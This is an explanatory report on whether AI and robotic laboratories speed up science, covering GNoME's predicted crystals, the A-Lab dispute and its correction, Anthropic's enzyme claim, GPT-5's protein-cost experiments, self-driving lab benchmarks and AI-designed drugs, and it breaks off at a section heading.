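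Much of the remaining time went on certification. To establish the minimum strength that aircraft designers may rely on, engineers commonly need at least 100 tests on metal from ten separate production batches. They can run the tests in parallel, but a steelmaker first has to make ten batches at full scale. Seven years is well below the official baseline, and a second project might be expected to go faster than the first. But both projects started before the Materials Genome Initiative began in 2011, so they can't be credited to it. Advocates also picked these projects as successes, and nobody has published a matching list of computer-designed alloys that failed.

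### Two million predicted crystals

Computers can also search for new materials by brute force, without making anything. Physicists can estimate the energy of a crystal from the behaviour of its electrons, which tells them whether the crystal is likely to hold together. The standard measure is

*E*(above hull) = *E*(candidate) − *E*(best alternative)

where the best alternative is the lowest-energy mixture of other compounds with the same overall composition. If the result is above zero, the candidate could lower its energy by breaking up into that mixture. Diamond has a value slightly above zero and lasts indefinitely, so the test is a guide rather than a law.

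DeepMind used this measure in a program called GNoME. Chemistry World's *Robotic chemistry lab joins forces with Google AI* says the company trained it on the Materials Project, an open database that Berkeley Lab set up in 2011. GNoME proposed crystals and predicted their energies. DeepMind then checked the promising ones with conventional calculations and retrained the program on the results. In 2023 the company reported 2.2 million structures that were more stable than the known alternatives. About 380,000 of them were still stable when compared with the other new structures as well. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted structures.

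In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), two materials chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined the GNoME list and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Many entries were small variations on known compounds, and thousands contained radioactive elements too scarce for practical use. Cheetham and Seshadri also argued that the word "material" should be reserved for compounds with some demonstrated use. DeepMind stood by its claims and pointed to the structures that others had made. Those structures support the energy calculations, but GNoME selected only for stability, and a stable compound is not necessarily useful.

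Another problem is disorder. In the calculations, every atom has a fixed place in a repeating pattern. In real crystals, similar elements often share the same set of places at random. Heat favours this arrangement, because there are so many more ways to be random than to be orderly. If two elements share their places equally, the advantage per shared place is

*k*·*T*·ln 2

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy, and *T* is the temperature above absolute zero. At 1,300 degrees above absolute zero, a common furnace temperature for ceramics, this comes to about 0.08 electronvolts. If the orderly pattern saves less energy than that, chemists who try to make it will probably get the random version, which may already be known and may have different properties. GNoME's energies apply at absolute zero, where this effect vanishes.

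In *Learning Crystallographic Disorder* (2025), Jakob, Walsh and colleagues trained a program on experimental records to recognise compounds likely to be disordered. It put roughly four-fifths of the compounds GNoME predicted to be stable in that category. This classification is also a prediction, and disordered crystals can be useful, including many used in batteries. But several of GNoME's ordered structures may correspond to a single disordered crystal in the laboratory, so the number of distinct new compounds is probably well below 380,000.

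As of October 2026, no company appears to have announced a product containing a compound first predicted by GNoME. This is weak evidence against the method, because on the official baseline of 10 to 20 years, a material predicted in 2023 would come into use between 2033 and 2043. The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Berkeley, has tried to make some predicted compounds.

A battery material from Microsoft and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has gone somewhat further. In 2024 their researchers reported using AI and conventional calculations to cut 32 million candidates to 18 in days. The laboratory made some of the 18 and built a working test battery with one, a solid that replaces part of the usual lithium with sodium. Chemists already knew the pure lithium and pure sodium versions of this compound, so the search had led to a mixture of two known materials. Before anyone can sell such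 a battery, engineers have to show that it survives years of charging and that a factory can make it cheaply, neither of which the calculations tested.

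## Have robot scientists made real discoveries?

Calculations can suggest a compound, but somebody still has to make it and identify the product. Since the early 2000s, researchers have built machines that do this work too. Software chooses a hypothesis or a target, robots run the experiment, and software interprets the result. These "robot scientists" have made a few real discoveries, most of them small. Several larger claims turned out to be overstated when other people checked them, usually because the finding was less new than it had seemed.

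### Adam and the yeast genes

The computer scientist Ross King and his colleagues built a robot called Adam at Aberystwyth University in Wales and described its results in *The Automation of Science* (2009). Adam worked on "orphan" enzymes in baker's yeast. Biologists knew that yeast carries out the reactions these enzymes speed up, but not which genes code for them.

The team gave the software a logical model of yeast metabolism, which listed the chemicals that turn into one another and, where known, the genes responsible. For each orphan enzyme, the software looked up genes that code for the same enzyme in other species and searched the yeast genome for similar sequences. Each match became a hypothesis that a particular gene codes for the enzyme. If the hypothesis is right, yeast without that gene should grow differently, and adding a chemical from further along the same pathway should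 help make up for the loss. The robot took a strain lacking the gene from a freezer, grew it with and without the chemical, and measured how cloudy the wells became. Adam could start more than 1,000 such experiments a day. People built the model, supplied the strains, restocked the machine and removed its waste.

Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes. Twelve hypotheses with no earlier evidence passed at the 5% significance level, though with 20 tests one of the twelve could easily be a fluke. For an enzyme that yeast uses to make the amino acid lysine, the researchers purified the proteins from Adam's candidate genes and measured the reaction by hand. Their results agreed with Adam's. This was a much more direct test than watching yeast grow, although the same team carried it out.

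The researchers also read the literature on all 20 genes and found strong existing evidence for six of the hypotheses. Adam had treated those enzymes as orphans because its database was incomplete. These six were not discoveries, but they showed that the method could reach correct answers.

### Eve and triclosan

King's group designed its second robot, Eve, to look for drugs against malaria and other neglected tropical diseases. Its tests used yeast in which the researchers had replaced an essential gene with either the parasite's version or the human one. The strains glowed in different colours, so Eve could grow them together and look for compounds that slowed the strain with the parasite's gene but not the one with the human gene. A compound had to enter a living cell to score well. Eve could also use early results to predict which compounds to test next.

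In 2015 the group reported that TNP-470, an experimental cancer drug, strongly blocks an enzyme called DHFR in the malaria parasite *Plasmodium vivax*. In 2018 it reported that triclosan, an antibacterial ingredient in some toothpastes, blocks DHFR in two malaria parasites, including versions resistant to an older drug. Scientists already knew that triclosan could kill the parasites and that it acted on another enzyme, which matters mainly while the parasites are in the liver. The new finding was that triclosan also acts on DHFR, which matters once they reach the blood. The researchers gave four lines of evidence for this, some of them from follow-up experiments done by people.

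Neither compound appears to have become a malaria treatment. The FDA had already barred triclosan from consumer soaps in 2016 because manufacturers had not shown that it was safe for long-term daily use or worked better than plain soap and water. Eve's result added to knowledge of how an old compound works, but it was only the kind of starting point that a good screen supplies.

### The A-Lab's 41 compounds

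The A-Lab at Berkeley makes inorganic powders by heating mixtures of other powders. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) originally reported that in 17 days the lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted. The paper's title originally ended with "novel materials" instead of "inorganic materials".

The team searched the Materials Project for materials that were missing from the main database of known crystals and were predicted to be stable or nearly so by calculations cross-checked against DeepMind's. It excluded materials containing rare, toxic or radioactive elements, then those likely to react with air, which left 146 candidates. From these it picked the ones with readily available ingredients.

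For each target, a program trained on 33,343 published procedures proposed up to five recipes, based on similar materials. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground up the product and measured it with X-rays. If the target made up less than half of the product, another program used the reactions observed so far to suggest a different recipe. The laboratory tried 353 recipes, about 21 a day, and 30% of them worked. Published procedures had inspired the recipes for 30 of the 36 successes that the team still counts, so the learning step was less important than the word "autonomous" might suggest. People loaded the powders, cleaned sample holders, fixed faults and took over the analysis when the automated analysis fitted the data badly.

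The dispute is about how the laboratory knew what it had made. A powder contains vast numbers of tiny crystals pointing in all directions. In each crystal the atoms lie in evenly spaced layers, and X-rays reflected from successive layers reinforce each other only at an angle *θ* that satisfies

*λ* = 2*d* sin *θ*

where *λ* is the wavelength of the X-rays and *d* the distance between layers. A detector moves through a range of angles and records a peak for each set of layers. The positions of the peaks give the size and shape of the crystal's repeating unit, and their heights depend on which atoms sit where.

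In the A-Lab, one program guessed which compounds were in the powder, and a second adjusted a calculated pattern until it matched the measured one as closely as possible. Chemists call this Rietveld refinement. It minimises

Σ *w*ᵢ(*y*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ)²

where *y*ᵢ is the measured intensity at each angle, *c*ᵢ the calculated one, and *w*ᵢ a weight that counts precise readings more heavily. This finds the best version of whatever structure the chemist or program supplies, but a different structure that nobody tried might fit just as well.

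### What the critics found

Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, objected soon after publication. He then co-authored *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which reanalysed all 43 claimed compounds and concluded that none was new. The 43 were the 41 plus two that the Berkeley team had obtained by regrinding and reheating samples by hand. For seven of them, the A-Lab's own analysis had put the target at less than half of the product. The table shows the problems the paper found in the other 36, some of which had more than one.

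| Problem | Samples out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits very badly, often missing strong peaks | 18 |
| The structure used for the fit differs from the predicted one | 8 |
| A known disordered version exists, with no evidence for the predicted order | 24 |
| The compound is correct but already reported | 3 |

Disorder was the most common problem, because the A-Lab's targets, like DeepMind's predictions, were perfectly ordered crystals. Mg₃NiO₄, one of the two hand-finished compounds, shows how a chemist can tell an ordered crystal from a disordered one. In the predicted crystal, layers whose metal atoms are half nickel and half magnesium alternate with layers whose only metal is magnesium, so the pattern repeats every 4.20 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre). For X-rays with the common wavelength of 1.54 ångströms, Bragg's law gives *θ* = 10.6°, which appears as a peak at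 21.1° because instruments report twice the angle. If nickel and magnesium mix at random, every layer is the same on average, so the pattern repeats at half the distance and that peak vanishes.

The A-Lab's pattern had no such peak. The size of the repeating unit also suggested a random mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide. The unit measures 4.214 ångströms in magnesium oxide and 4.172 in nickel oxide. The fitted value of 4.203 corresponds to about 26% nickel, close to the 25% in the recipe. Chemists have studied such mixtures for many years.

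X-rays can't always distinguish an ordered compound from a disordered one. Tin and antimony, neighbours in the periodic table, scatter X-rays almost equally, so the two versions of one of the A-Lab's lead compounds give nearly identical patterns. Leeman and colleagues found that the disordered version, which chemists reported in the 1980s, explained the data well when combined with some ordinary tin oxide. They point out that it belongs to the same family as Naples yellow, a pigment that ancient Egyptians used.

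The automated analysis was only partly responsible for the problems. When a predicted structure fitted badly and the Berkeley team suspected disorder, people substituted a disordered version and still counted the result as a success. The critics worked from curves traced from published graphs, so they did not claim that their own fits were definitive. For many samples, however, they needed only to show that a known material explained the pattern at least as well.

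Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project with Yan Zeng, replied on LinkedIn in December 2023 with extra data that he said confirmed the compounds. According to Chemistry World (2024), he accepted that a person could analyse the samples better but said the aim was "to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve". That is a fair answer to complaints about the quality of the fits, but not to the complaint that the materials were already known.

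*Nature* corrected the paper on 19 January 2026. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that they had meant the materials were new to the platform, "not necessarily new to science". They replaced "novel" with "inorganic" in the title and removed one compound that had mistakenly been in the training data. After analysing the patterns again by hand, they reclassified four more compounds as inconclusive. Outside reviewers checked the new analysis. The count is now 36 out of 57, or 63%. PubMed Central's copy of the corrected paper still has the old summary line about 41 novel compounds.

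The two sides now disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The corrected paper counts a target as made if the product is an ordered or a partly disordered version of it. By that rule, a powder can be a success for the A-Lab and a long-known material for its critics. The robots did make many of the compositions the team asked for, with little help, but nobody has established that any of them was a new material. Ceder remains optimistic about the approach. "I don't think people know what's about to hit them," he says in Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*

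### Claims from 2025 and 2026

Newer systems use language models to propose ideas, and people usually do the experiments. In February 2025 Google said its AI co-scientist took two days to suggest how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. A team at Imperial College London had reached the same explanation after years of work that it had not yet published. The team's experiments are good evidence that the suggestion was right. But the system had been given a 2023 paper in which the same team had published an important part of the answer.

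In May 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation, announced that its system Robin had identified ripasudil, a glaucoma drug, as a possible treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin proposed the drugs, people tested them on cells in dishes, and Robin analysed the data. The treated cells cleared away more debris, as the hypothesis predicted, but nobody has shown that the drug helps patients. Other researchers had already proposed related drugs for macular degeneration.

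A more convincing result came from using AI to design something new. In 2025 researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used a model trained on DNA to write genomes for relatives of ΦX174, a small virus that infects bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. Asimov Press' *AI-Designed Phages* notes that scientists had built synthetic genomes before but says people could not have designed some of the new ones by reasoning. A virus that kills bacteria is easy to tell from one that doesn't, and another laboratory can make the virus from its sequence and test it.

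### Anthropic's enzyme system

Anthropic, the company Amodei runs, formed a biology research group in spring 2026 and announced its first result on 23 September. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits the discovery to AI agents working "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The scientists asked the agents to search public DNA databases for interesting, little-studied reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA.

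*Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) reports that about 950 agents examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours. They narrowed some 3,500 candidate systems to 20 and wrote a report on each. In viruses that infect bacteria, one agent had noticed a long run of evenly spaced DNA repeats beside the gene for one of the enzymes and a second gene of unknown function. The layout resembles CRISPR, and Anthropic named the system ART. Earlier studies had already identified the enzyme. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* explains that the claim of novelty covers the repeats and the extra protein.

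People ran all the laboratory experiments. According to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus*, the scientists first reexamined data from a 2022 study of infected bacteria and found that the repeats produce many short RNA molecules. They then put the repeats into *E. coli* and found short RNAs there too. They have not shown that the enzyme is active, that it uses these RNAs, or what the system does for the virus, so Amodei's suggestion that it may be a new gene-editing mechanism goes far beyond the data. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* adds that other scientists have not yet reviewed the work and that, according to Amodei, a Stanford team had independently described a similar but distinct system.

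A few days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had made the discovery first. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times report, he claims the finding matched work his team had been sharing with Claude. He says he found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the RNAs from the same 2022 data more than a year before the announcement. The group had published none of this. In elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*, he adds that the enzymes belong to a known type called retrons and that the system is nothing like CRISPR.

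Mestre had uploaded drafts of his thesis to Claude, but he says he can't show that Anthropic used them. He told CNN he thinks it more likely that Anthropic's scientists knew more and guided the search more than the company implied, as reported in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, noted that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists and that the lead author used to work in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, a pioneer of CRISPR. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, a Russian summary of the New York Times report, Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see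 those conversations.

If Mestre's account is accurate, the finding is less new but more likely to be true, because a second group saw the same RNAs. Both groups relied on the same 2022 data, though, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had used independent data. The *E. coli* experiment is separate evidence, and another laboratory could repeat it fairly easily.

### What makes a discovery claim checkable?

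Whether a result counts as new depends on what the researchers compared it with. Adam's software used an incomplete database, and the A-Lab's targets came from a database that leaves out disordered crystals. In both cases, people found the missing records by reading papers. Such mistakes should become rarer because language models can read far more papers than a chemist can. But no literature search will find unpublished work.

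Researchers also have to show what they have made or found, using a test that would have given a different result for something already known. Leeman and colleagues recommend checking a new material against every known compound that could plausibly form from its ingredients, and against leftover ingredients. If X-rays cannot distinguish these possibilities, chemists need another technique. Measuring which elements a powder contains often gives only an average for the whole sample, so the product has to be nearly pure for this to work, but the A-Lab accepted anything more than half pure.

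Automation can help with replication. In a 2022 study, two teams used Eve to test 74 statements from breast cancer papers about how drugs change gene activity. They found significant evidence that 43 of the statements were repeatable, and that only 22 held across teams or cell lines. A robot that follows a written protocol also leaves a detailed record. King's group linked Adam's 6.6 million growth measurements to the hypotheses they tested, so others could trace how the machine reached each conclusion.

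Deciding who deserves credit requires a different record, one that shows what instructions people gave, how many results they discarded, and what the model had already seen. Readers can't judge how good Anthropic's agents are at spotting important systems without knowing what became of the other 19 reports. Anthropic could also repeat the search with a version of Claude whose training ended before Mestre uploaded his drafts. If the older model found the same repeats without extra guidance, that would largely answer his concern about training data. If it failed, that might only be because older models are less capable.

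## How much faster are self-driving labs?

In most self-driving laboratories, researchers choose a property to improve and the settings that may change, and the laboratory searches for the best combination. This can be useful even if it discovers nothing new. Claimed speedups range from 2 to 1,000 times. In published comparisons, the typical self-driving laboratory needed about a sixth as many experiments as the method it was compared with, but that method usually chose experiments at random.

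### How the loop works

Researchers at North Carolina State University and Brown University built a system called PoLARIS to make brighter light-emitting crystals. PoLARIS ran 120 experiments in 12 hours, or one every six minutes, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية… الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صميم الاكتشاف*. Each reaction takes place in a small flowing droplet, and instruments measure the light from the product. An algorithm then uses the result to choose the proportions, temperature and reaction time for the next droplet.

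Most such laboratories choose experiments by Bayesian optimisation, which has two parts, as Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery*. A statistical model, the surrogate, predicts the result of every possible experiment and how uncertain each prediction is. A rule, the acquisition function, then scores the possible experiments. One common rule is

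score = *μ*(*x*) + *κ* · *σ*(*x*)

where *μ*(*x*) is the predicted result with settings *x*, *σ*(*x*) is the uncertainty, and *κ* sets how much weight uncertainty gets. Suppose one recipe resembles the best so far and has a predicted brightness of 70, with an uncertainty of 2. Another is unlike anything the laboratory has tried, and its prediction is 60 with an uncertainty of 10. If *κ* is 2, the scores are 74 and 80, so the robots make the unfamiliar recipe. If *κ* is 0.5, the scores are 71 and 65, and they make the familiar one.

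### Fewer experiments or better results

Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking self-driving labs*, reviewed the evidence using two measures. The acceleration factor compares how many experiments two strategies need to reach the same result:

acceleration factor = *n*(reference) / *n*(self-driving)

The enhancement factor compares their best results after the same number of experiments:

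enhancement factor = *y*(self-driving) / *y*(reference)

The acceleration and enhancement factors can differ widely, as they did for BEAR, a robot at Boston University that makes and tests small plastic structures to find the toughest. As a reference, researchers tested a grid of 600 designs three times each, or 1,800 tests. BEAR found a tougher design in 100 tests, an acceleration factor of 18. But its enhancement factor was only about 1.2, so its best structure was about 20% tougher than the reference's after the same number of tests. A simple search soon finds a fairly tough design, so even a perfect algorithm could not have done much better on this measure.

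The acceleration factor also depends on which result researchers choose as the target. With a different target, the same comparison between BEAR and the grid gives a factor of 56.

### What the comparisons leave out

Adesiji and colleagues found 63 comparisons in 42 studies. The acceleration factors ranged from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6. The table shows five of the comparisons.

| What the laboratory was improving | Rival | Data | Settings varied | Acceleration factor |
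|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature for making a material | Human experts | Simulated | 1 | 1.3 |
| Conductivity of a battery liquid | Random choice | Replayed | 3 | 6 |
| Toughness of plastic structures | Grid | New experiments | 4 | 18 |
| Light from quantum dots | Evenly spread samples | New experiments | 9 | 37.5 |
| Conductivity and processing temperature of palladium films | Random choice | Replayed | 4 | 100 |

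The factor tended to rise with the number of settings. If the good values cover a tenth of the range of each setting, a random search needs about ten tries to find them when there is one setting and about 10,000 when there are four. An algorithm can learn which changes help and avoid most of those tries. But the factors varied widely even for the same number of settings, from 1.4 to 100 for four settings.

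Adesiji and colleagues examined 111 papers on self-driving laboratories, and only about 40% of them tried to measure the gain. Researchers whose algorithm saved little had less reason to publish a comparison, so the true median gain may be less than sixfold.

Most comparisons also replayed old data. Researchers take a table of finished experiments, hide the results, and count how many the algorithm has to look up before it finds a good one. This requires no new lab work, but the algorithm can choose only experiments already in the table. Replaying does not seem to have inflated the figures, though. Among the 33 factors that Adesiji and colleagues list, the 19 from replayed data have a median of 5, and the seven from new experiments have a median of 18. Three of those seven come from the BEAR team, so the difference may not mean much.

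The studies usually compared algorithms with random choice, and no competent chemist works that way. Only two of the 33 factors compare an algorithm with people, and both are 1.3. In the first row of the table, experts needed 13 or 14 trials and the algorithm needed ten. In a larger contest, 50 expert chemists and an algorithm chose experiments for a reaction with ten settings, and the results came from data already collected. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments, but by the fifteenth the algorithm was ahead on average. Within 50 experiments it found the best possible conditions, which none of the chemists found. This suggests that algorithms have an advantage over experts, at least in a long search among fixed options.

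Researchers usually calculate the acceleration factor without counting the work of setting up the laboratory and deciding what range of settings to search. Suppose a self-driving laboratory needs 100 experiments where the method it is compared with needs 600, but researchers first run 200 experiments to get the robots working. Counting those 200, the acceleration factor is 2 instead of 6. If they reuse the set-up for ten similar projects, the factor rises to 5.

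The quantum-dot figure in the table has a similar problem. Researchers first ran 150 experiments spread evenly over the nine settings, and the algorithm then beat the best result from those experiments in four rounds. The factor of 37.5 is 150 divided by 4, but the algorithm had learned from all 150 and could not have succeeded in four rounds without them.

### The mobile robot chemist

The best-known demonstration is a robot described in *A mobile robotic chemist* (Burger, Maffettone and Gusev, 2020), which moves around an ordinary laboratory and uses the same instruments as people. Andrew Cooper's team at the University of Liverpool built it to search for catalysts that use light to make hydrogen from water. In eight days it ran 688 experiments with ten variables, choosing them in batches by Bayesian optimisation. The best mixtures were six times as active as the ones it started with.

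Times Higher Education's *Robot scientist ‘works 1,000 times faster’ than human researchers* reports that the robot finished the optimisation in two to three days and that a person would be expected to need several months. Even if the person took six months and the robot two days, the robot would be only about 90 times as fast, not 1,000. The human time was also an estimate, because nobody worked through the same problem by hand.

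### GPT-5 and cheaper proteins

Language models have begun to choose which experiments to run. In the largest published campaign, OpenAI's GPT-5 designed experiments for a robotic laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks in Boston. The goal was to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, in which scientists make a protein without living cells by mixing its DNA with an extract of broken-open bacteria, an energy source, salts and other ingredients.

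*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes six rounds of experiments over six months. Each plate held 78 recipes, with four copies of each. GPT-5 received the results, wrote notes on them and designed the next plates. The laboratory tried about 36,000 recipes, including tests outside the six rounds. People also made changes along the way.

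| Round | Plates | What people changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | Adjusted several stock solutions so that robots could dispense them accurately |
| 2 | 32 | No major change |
| 3 | 64 | Began adding ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 4 | 48 | Supplied new DNA and better cell extract, and gave GPT-5 web access, analysis software and the paper describing the previous record |
| 5 | 62 | No major change |
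| 6 | 128 | Ranked designs using criteria written by experts |

The best recipe made a standard fluorescent protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698. It also produced 27% more protein per litre. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports that GPT-5 reached the record within three rounds and two months of getting web access and papers.

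Only part of that 40% was due to GPT-5. On the published figures, a litre of the mixture cost about $390 less than in the previous record, and about $330 of that saving came from using less cell extract and DNA. The laboratory's standard procedure fixed both amounts, so GPT-5 did not find that saving. Its recipes did use cheaper ingredients and probably contributed to the higher yield, but so did the better extract and DNA that Ginkgo's staff prepared. GPT-5 did show some understanding of the chemistry. Before it had access to the paper on the previous record, it suggested several of the low-cost ingredients that had made that record possible.

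The robots did most of the handling, but Ginkgo's staff wrote all the robots' instructions, prepared the ingredients, and loaded and unloaded the machines. They also retested the best recipes by hand in small tubes, and those tests set the record. Only two of the 480 plates had serious design errors. On one of these plates, a units mistake filled every well with nothing but two sugars.

Nobody tested an ordinary Bayesian algorithm or a team of biochemists with the same robots, so there is no acceleration factor for GPT-5. The number of experiments may have mattered more than how well GPT-5 chose them. Sequoia Capital's *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research*, which summarizes an interview with Ginkgo's chief executive, Jason Kelly, attributes the result to running experiments around the clock and sharing data among many parallel hypotheses rather than to superior intelligence.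 The gain may also be narrow. When the team used one of the best recipes to make 12 other proteins, only six appeared in large enough amounts to see in a standard laboratory test.

Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden gave a language model a smaller role. The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn* reports that their system used formal logic and measurements of yeast chemistry to generate 1,933 hypotheses. The language model then helped design tests and turn them into robot instructions. People selected hypotheses about five amino acids for testing and did some of the physical work. One result was that a compound called aminoadipate partly protects yeast from formic acid. The study shows that the parts can work together, but it does not show whether they save time.

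### Costs, idle time and repairs

The acceleration factor counts experiments, but a laboratory also has to pay for its machines. The average cost of an experiment is

*m* + *F* / *N*

where *m* is the cost of materials for one experiment, *F* the yearly cost of machines, space, repairs and staff, and *N* the number of experiments in a year. Suppose *m* is $10 and *F* is $1 million. At 50,000 experiments a year, each costs $30. If the robots stand idle most of the time and do only 5,000, each costs $210. A self-driving laboratory that needs fewer experiments can therefore still cost more than a chemist at a bench.

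Kelly, whose company Ginkgo sells laboratory automation, claims that it can shift research spending from 95% overhead to 90% materials and give ten times as much data per dollar. In the example above, materials would reach 90% of the cost only if the laboratory ran about 900,000 experiments a year.

Machines can sit idle while researchers prepare a new kind of experiment. At Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government lab, a scientist and an engineer can take weeks to turn an experiment into robot instructions, according to the lab's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments*. Researchers there have built a language-model system to write these instructions faster. Changing the equipment can take longer. Cooper told Chemistry World that adding an instrument to a fixed automated system is expensive and can take a year, so his team built a robot that could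 use existing instruments.

Breakdowns also matter more when nobody is watching the experiments. Lab Online's *Robot chemist discovers a new catalyst* reports that the Liverpool robot worked for 172 of 192 hours, and that making it reliable was the hardest part of the project. If an experiment has 20 handling steps and each fails once in a thousand attempts, about 2% of experiments will go wrong. Over 688 experiments, that would be about 14 failures, or nearly two a day.

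The preprint *Return on Experiment* (2026) proposes that laboratories report the information gained per unit of time, money or materials alongside existing measures, such as the number of experiments needed to reach a target. *Science acceleration and accessibility with self-driving labs* (Canty, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) discusses central facilities that many researchers could share. Sharing would spread the fixed costs and might keep the machines busier, but switching between users' experiments would take time.

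### Zymergen's one product

Zymergen, a California company, used robots and machine learning to alter the genes of microbes so that they would make useful materials. It raised about $530 million when it first sold shares to the public in April 2021. Its only product ready for sale was Hyaline, a thin film for electronic screens.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later found that Zymergen had misled these investors. The company had claimed a $1 billion market for Hyaline in displays, but the SEC considered the assumptions behind this figure unreasonable (Govind, 2024, *Zymergen Pays $30 Million to Settle SEC’s Misleading IPO Charges*). The estimate included products that Hyaline was poorly suited to. Zymergen's finance staff had made sales forecasts without consulting the sales team (BCLP, 2024, *SEC penalizes company for "unsupported hype"*). Ginkgo bought Zymergen in 2022,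 and Zymergen filed for bankruptcy in October 2023. The company agreed to a $30 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. In June 2026 a court gave initial approval to a separate $125 million settlement between investors and Zymergen's former executives, underwriters and large shareholders (Price, 2026, *Zymergen Investors Get First OK For $125M Settlement*).

The SEC's case concerned what Zymergen told investors about Hyaline, not the speed of its robots, which may have worked as well as the company said. But investors were paying for materials that customers would buy, and after years of automated research Zymergen had one product, which had technical problems and few buyers.

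### The new ventures

Investors have since put large sums into companies that combine language models with robotic laboratories. Liam Fedus, who helped create ChatGPT, and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who led DeepMind's GNoME project, founded Periodic Labs in 2025. The company raised $300 million in its first round, according to SiliconANGLE's *Periodic Labs raises $300M to accelerate scientific research with AI* (2025). Contrary Research's *Periodic Labs* describes the company's main goal as finding a superconductor that works at higher temperatures. Fedus argues in Datamation's *Periodic Labs Powers Up for 'Scientific AI Advances'* that its laboratories will produce data available nowhere else, including results from failed experiments, which scientists seldom publish. As of late 2026, the company does not appear to have announced a new superconductor or published an acceleration factor.

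Lila Sciences, founded in 2023, had raised $550 million by the end of 2025. Sacra's *Lila Sciences* reports that in June 2026 the company was discussing raising another $2 billion at a value of about $8.5 billion before the new money, more than six times its value in October 2025. The increase reflects investors' expectations and is weak evidence of what the company's laboratories have found.

*How Radical AI is building a self-driving materials lab* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that Radical AI, whose chief scientist is Gerbrand Ceder of the A-Lab, can make and measure more than 25 alloys a day. That would be about 9,000 a year, but they are intermediate outputs. Rock-Torcivia also repeats a claim that researchers using AI discover 44% more materials. The same figure appears in a 2024 paper by a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In 2025, the institute said it had no confidence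 in the paper's data.

The American government began its own effort, the Genesis Mission, in November 2025. Chemical Processing's *AI Accelerates Search For Higher-Temperature Superconductors* describes it as a $5 billion multi-agency programme that made 278 awards in July 2026. A team at Tulane University received $750,000 to show within nine months that AI can speed up the search for superconductors, and could get up to $15 million more if it succeeds.

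Dario Gil, the official in charge of the programme, wants it to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Science*, which summarises a Bloomberg report. His example of progress after one year was an electricity grid simulation that runs 1,000 times faster, which is a gain in computing rather than in experiments. The Tulane team's nine months will not end until spring 2027.

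## Do AI-designed drugs succeed more often?

Companies that use AI to find drugs have had compounds in human trials for several years, and so far these compounds seem to pass phase I more often than other drugs do. They have not shown a clear advantage in phase II, which first tests whether a drug works. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, last checked in November 2026, lists no AI-discovered drug with full FDA approval.

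### What counts as an AI-designed drug?

Companies can use AI to choose a target, design a molecule, find a new use for an existing drug or decide which patients should receive one. In *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, Roland (2026) reports that companies most often use AI to design a molecule, typically for a target that biologists already know. Fewer companies use it to find the target, and only a handful use it for both. A new target is usually riskier than a known one.

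By some definitions, an AI-designed drug has already been approved. In 2020 the company BenevolentAI used its software to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for Covid-19, and the FDA approved it for that use in 2022. But chemists had designed the molecule years earlier without the software.

Trial registries do not record whether a company used AI, so anyone counting these drugs has to decide which ones qualify. *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, cites an analysis presented at a cancer conference that found 117 drugs from 63 companies. Sixty had completed phase I and eight had completed phase II. Another tally has more than 173 drugs in clinical development. An earlier count of 75 drugs included ten phase II results, two more than the analysis of 117 drugs, so the two teams must have used different rules.

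### Success in phase I and phase II

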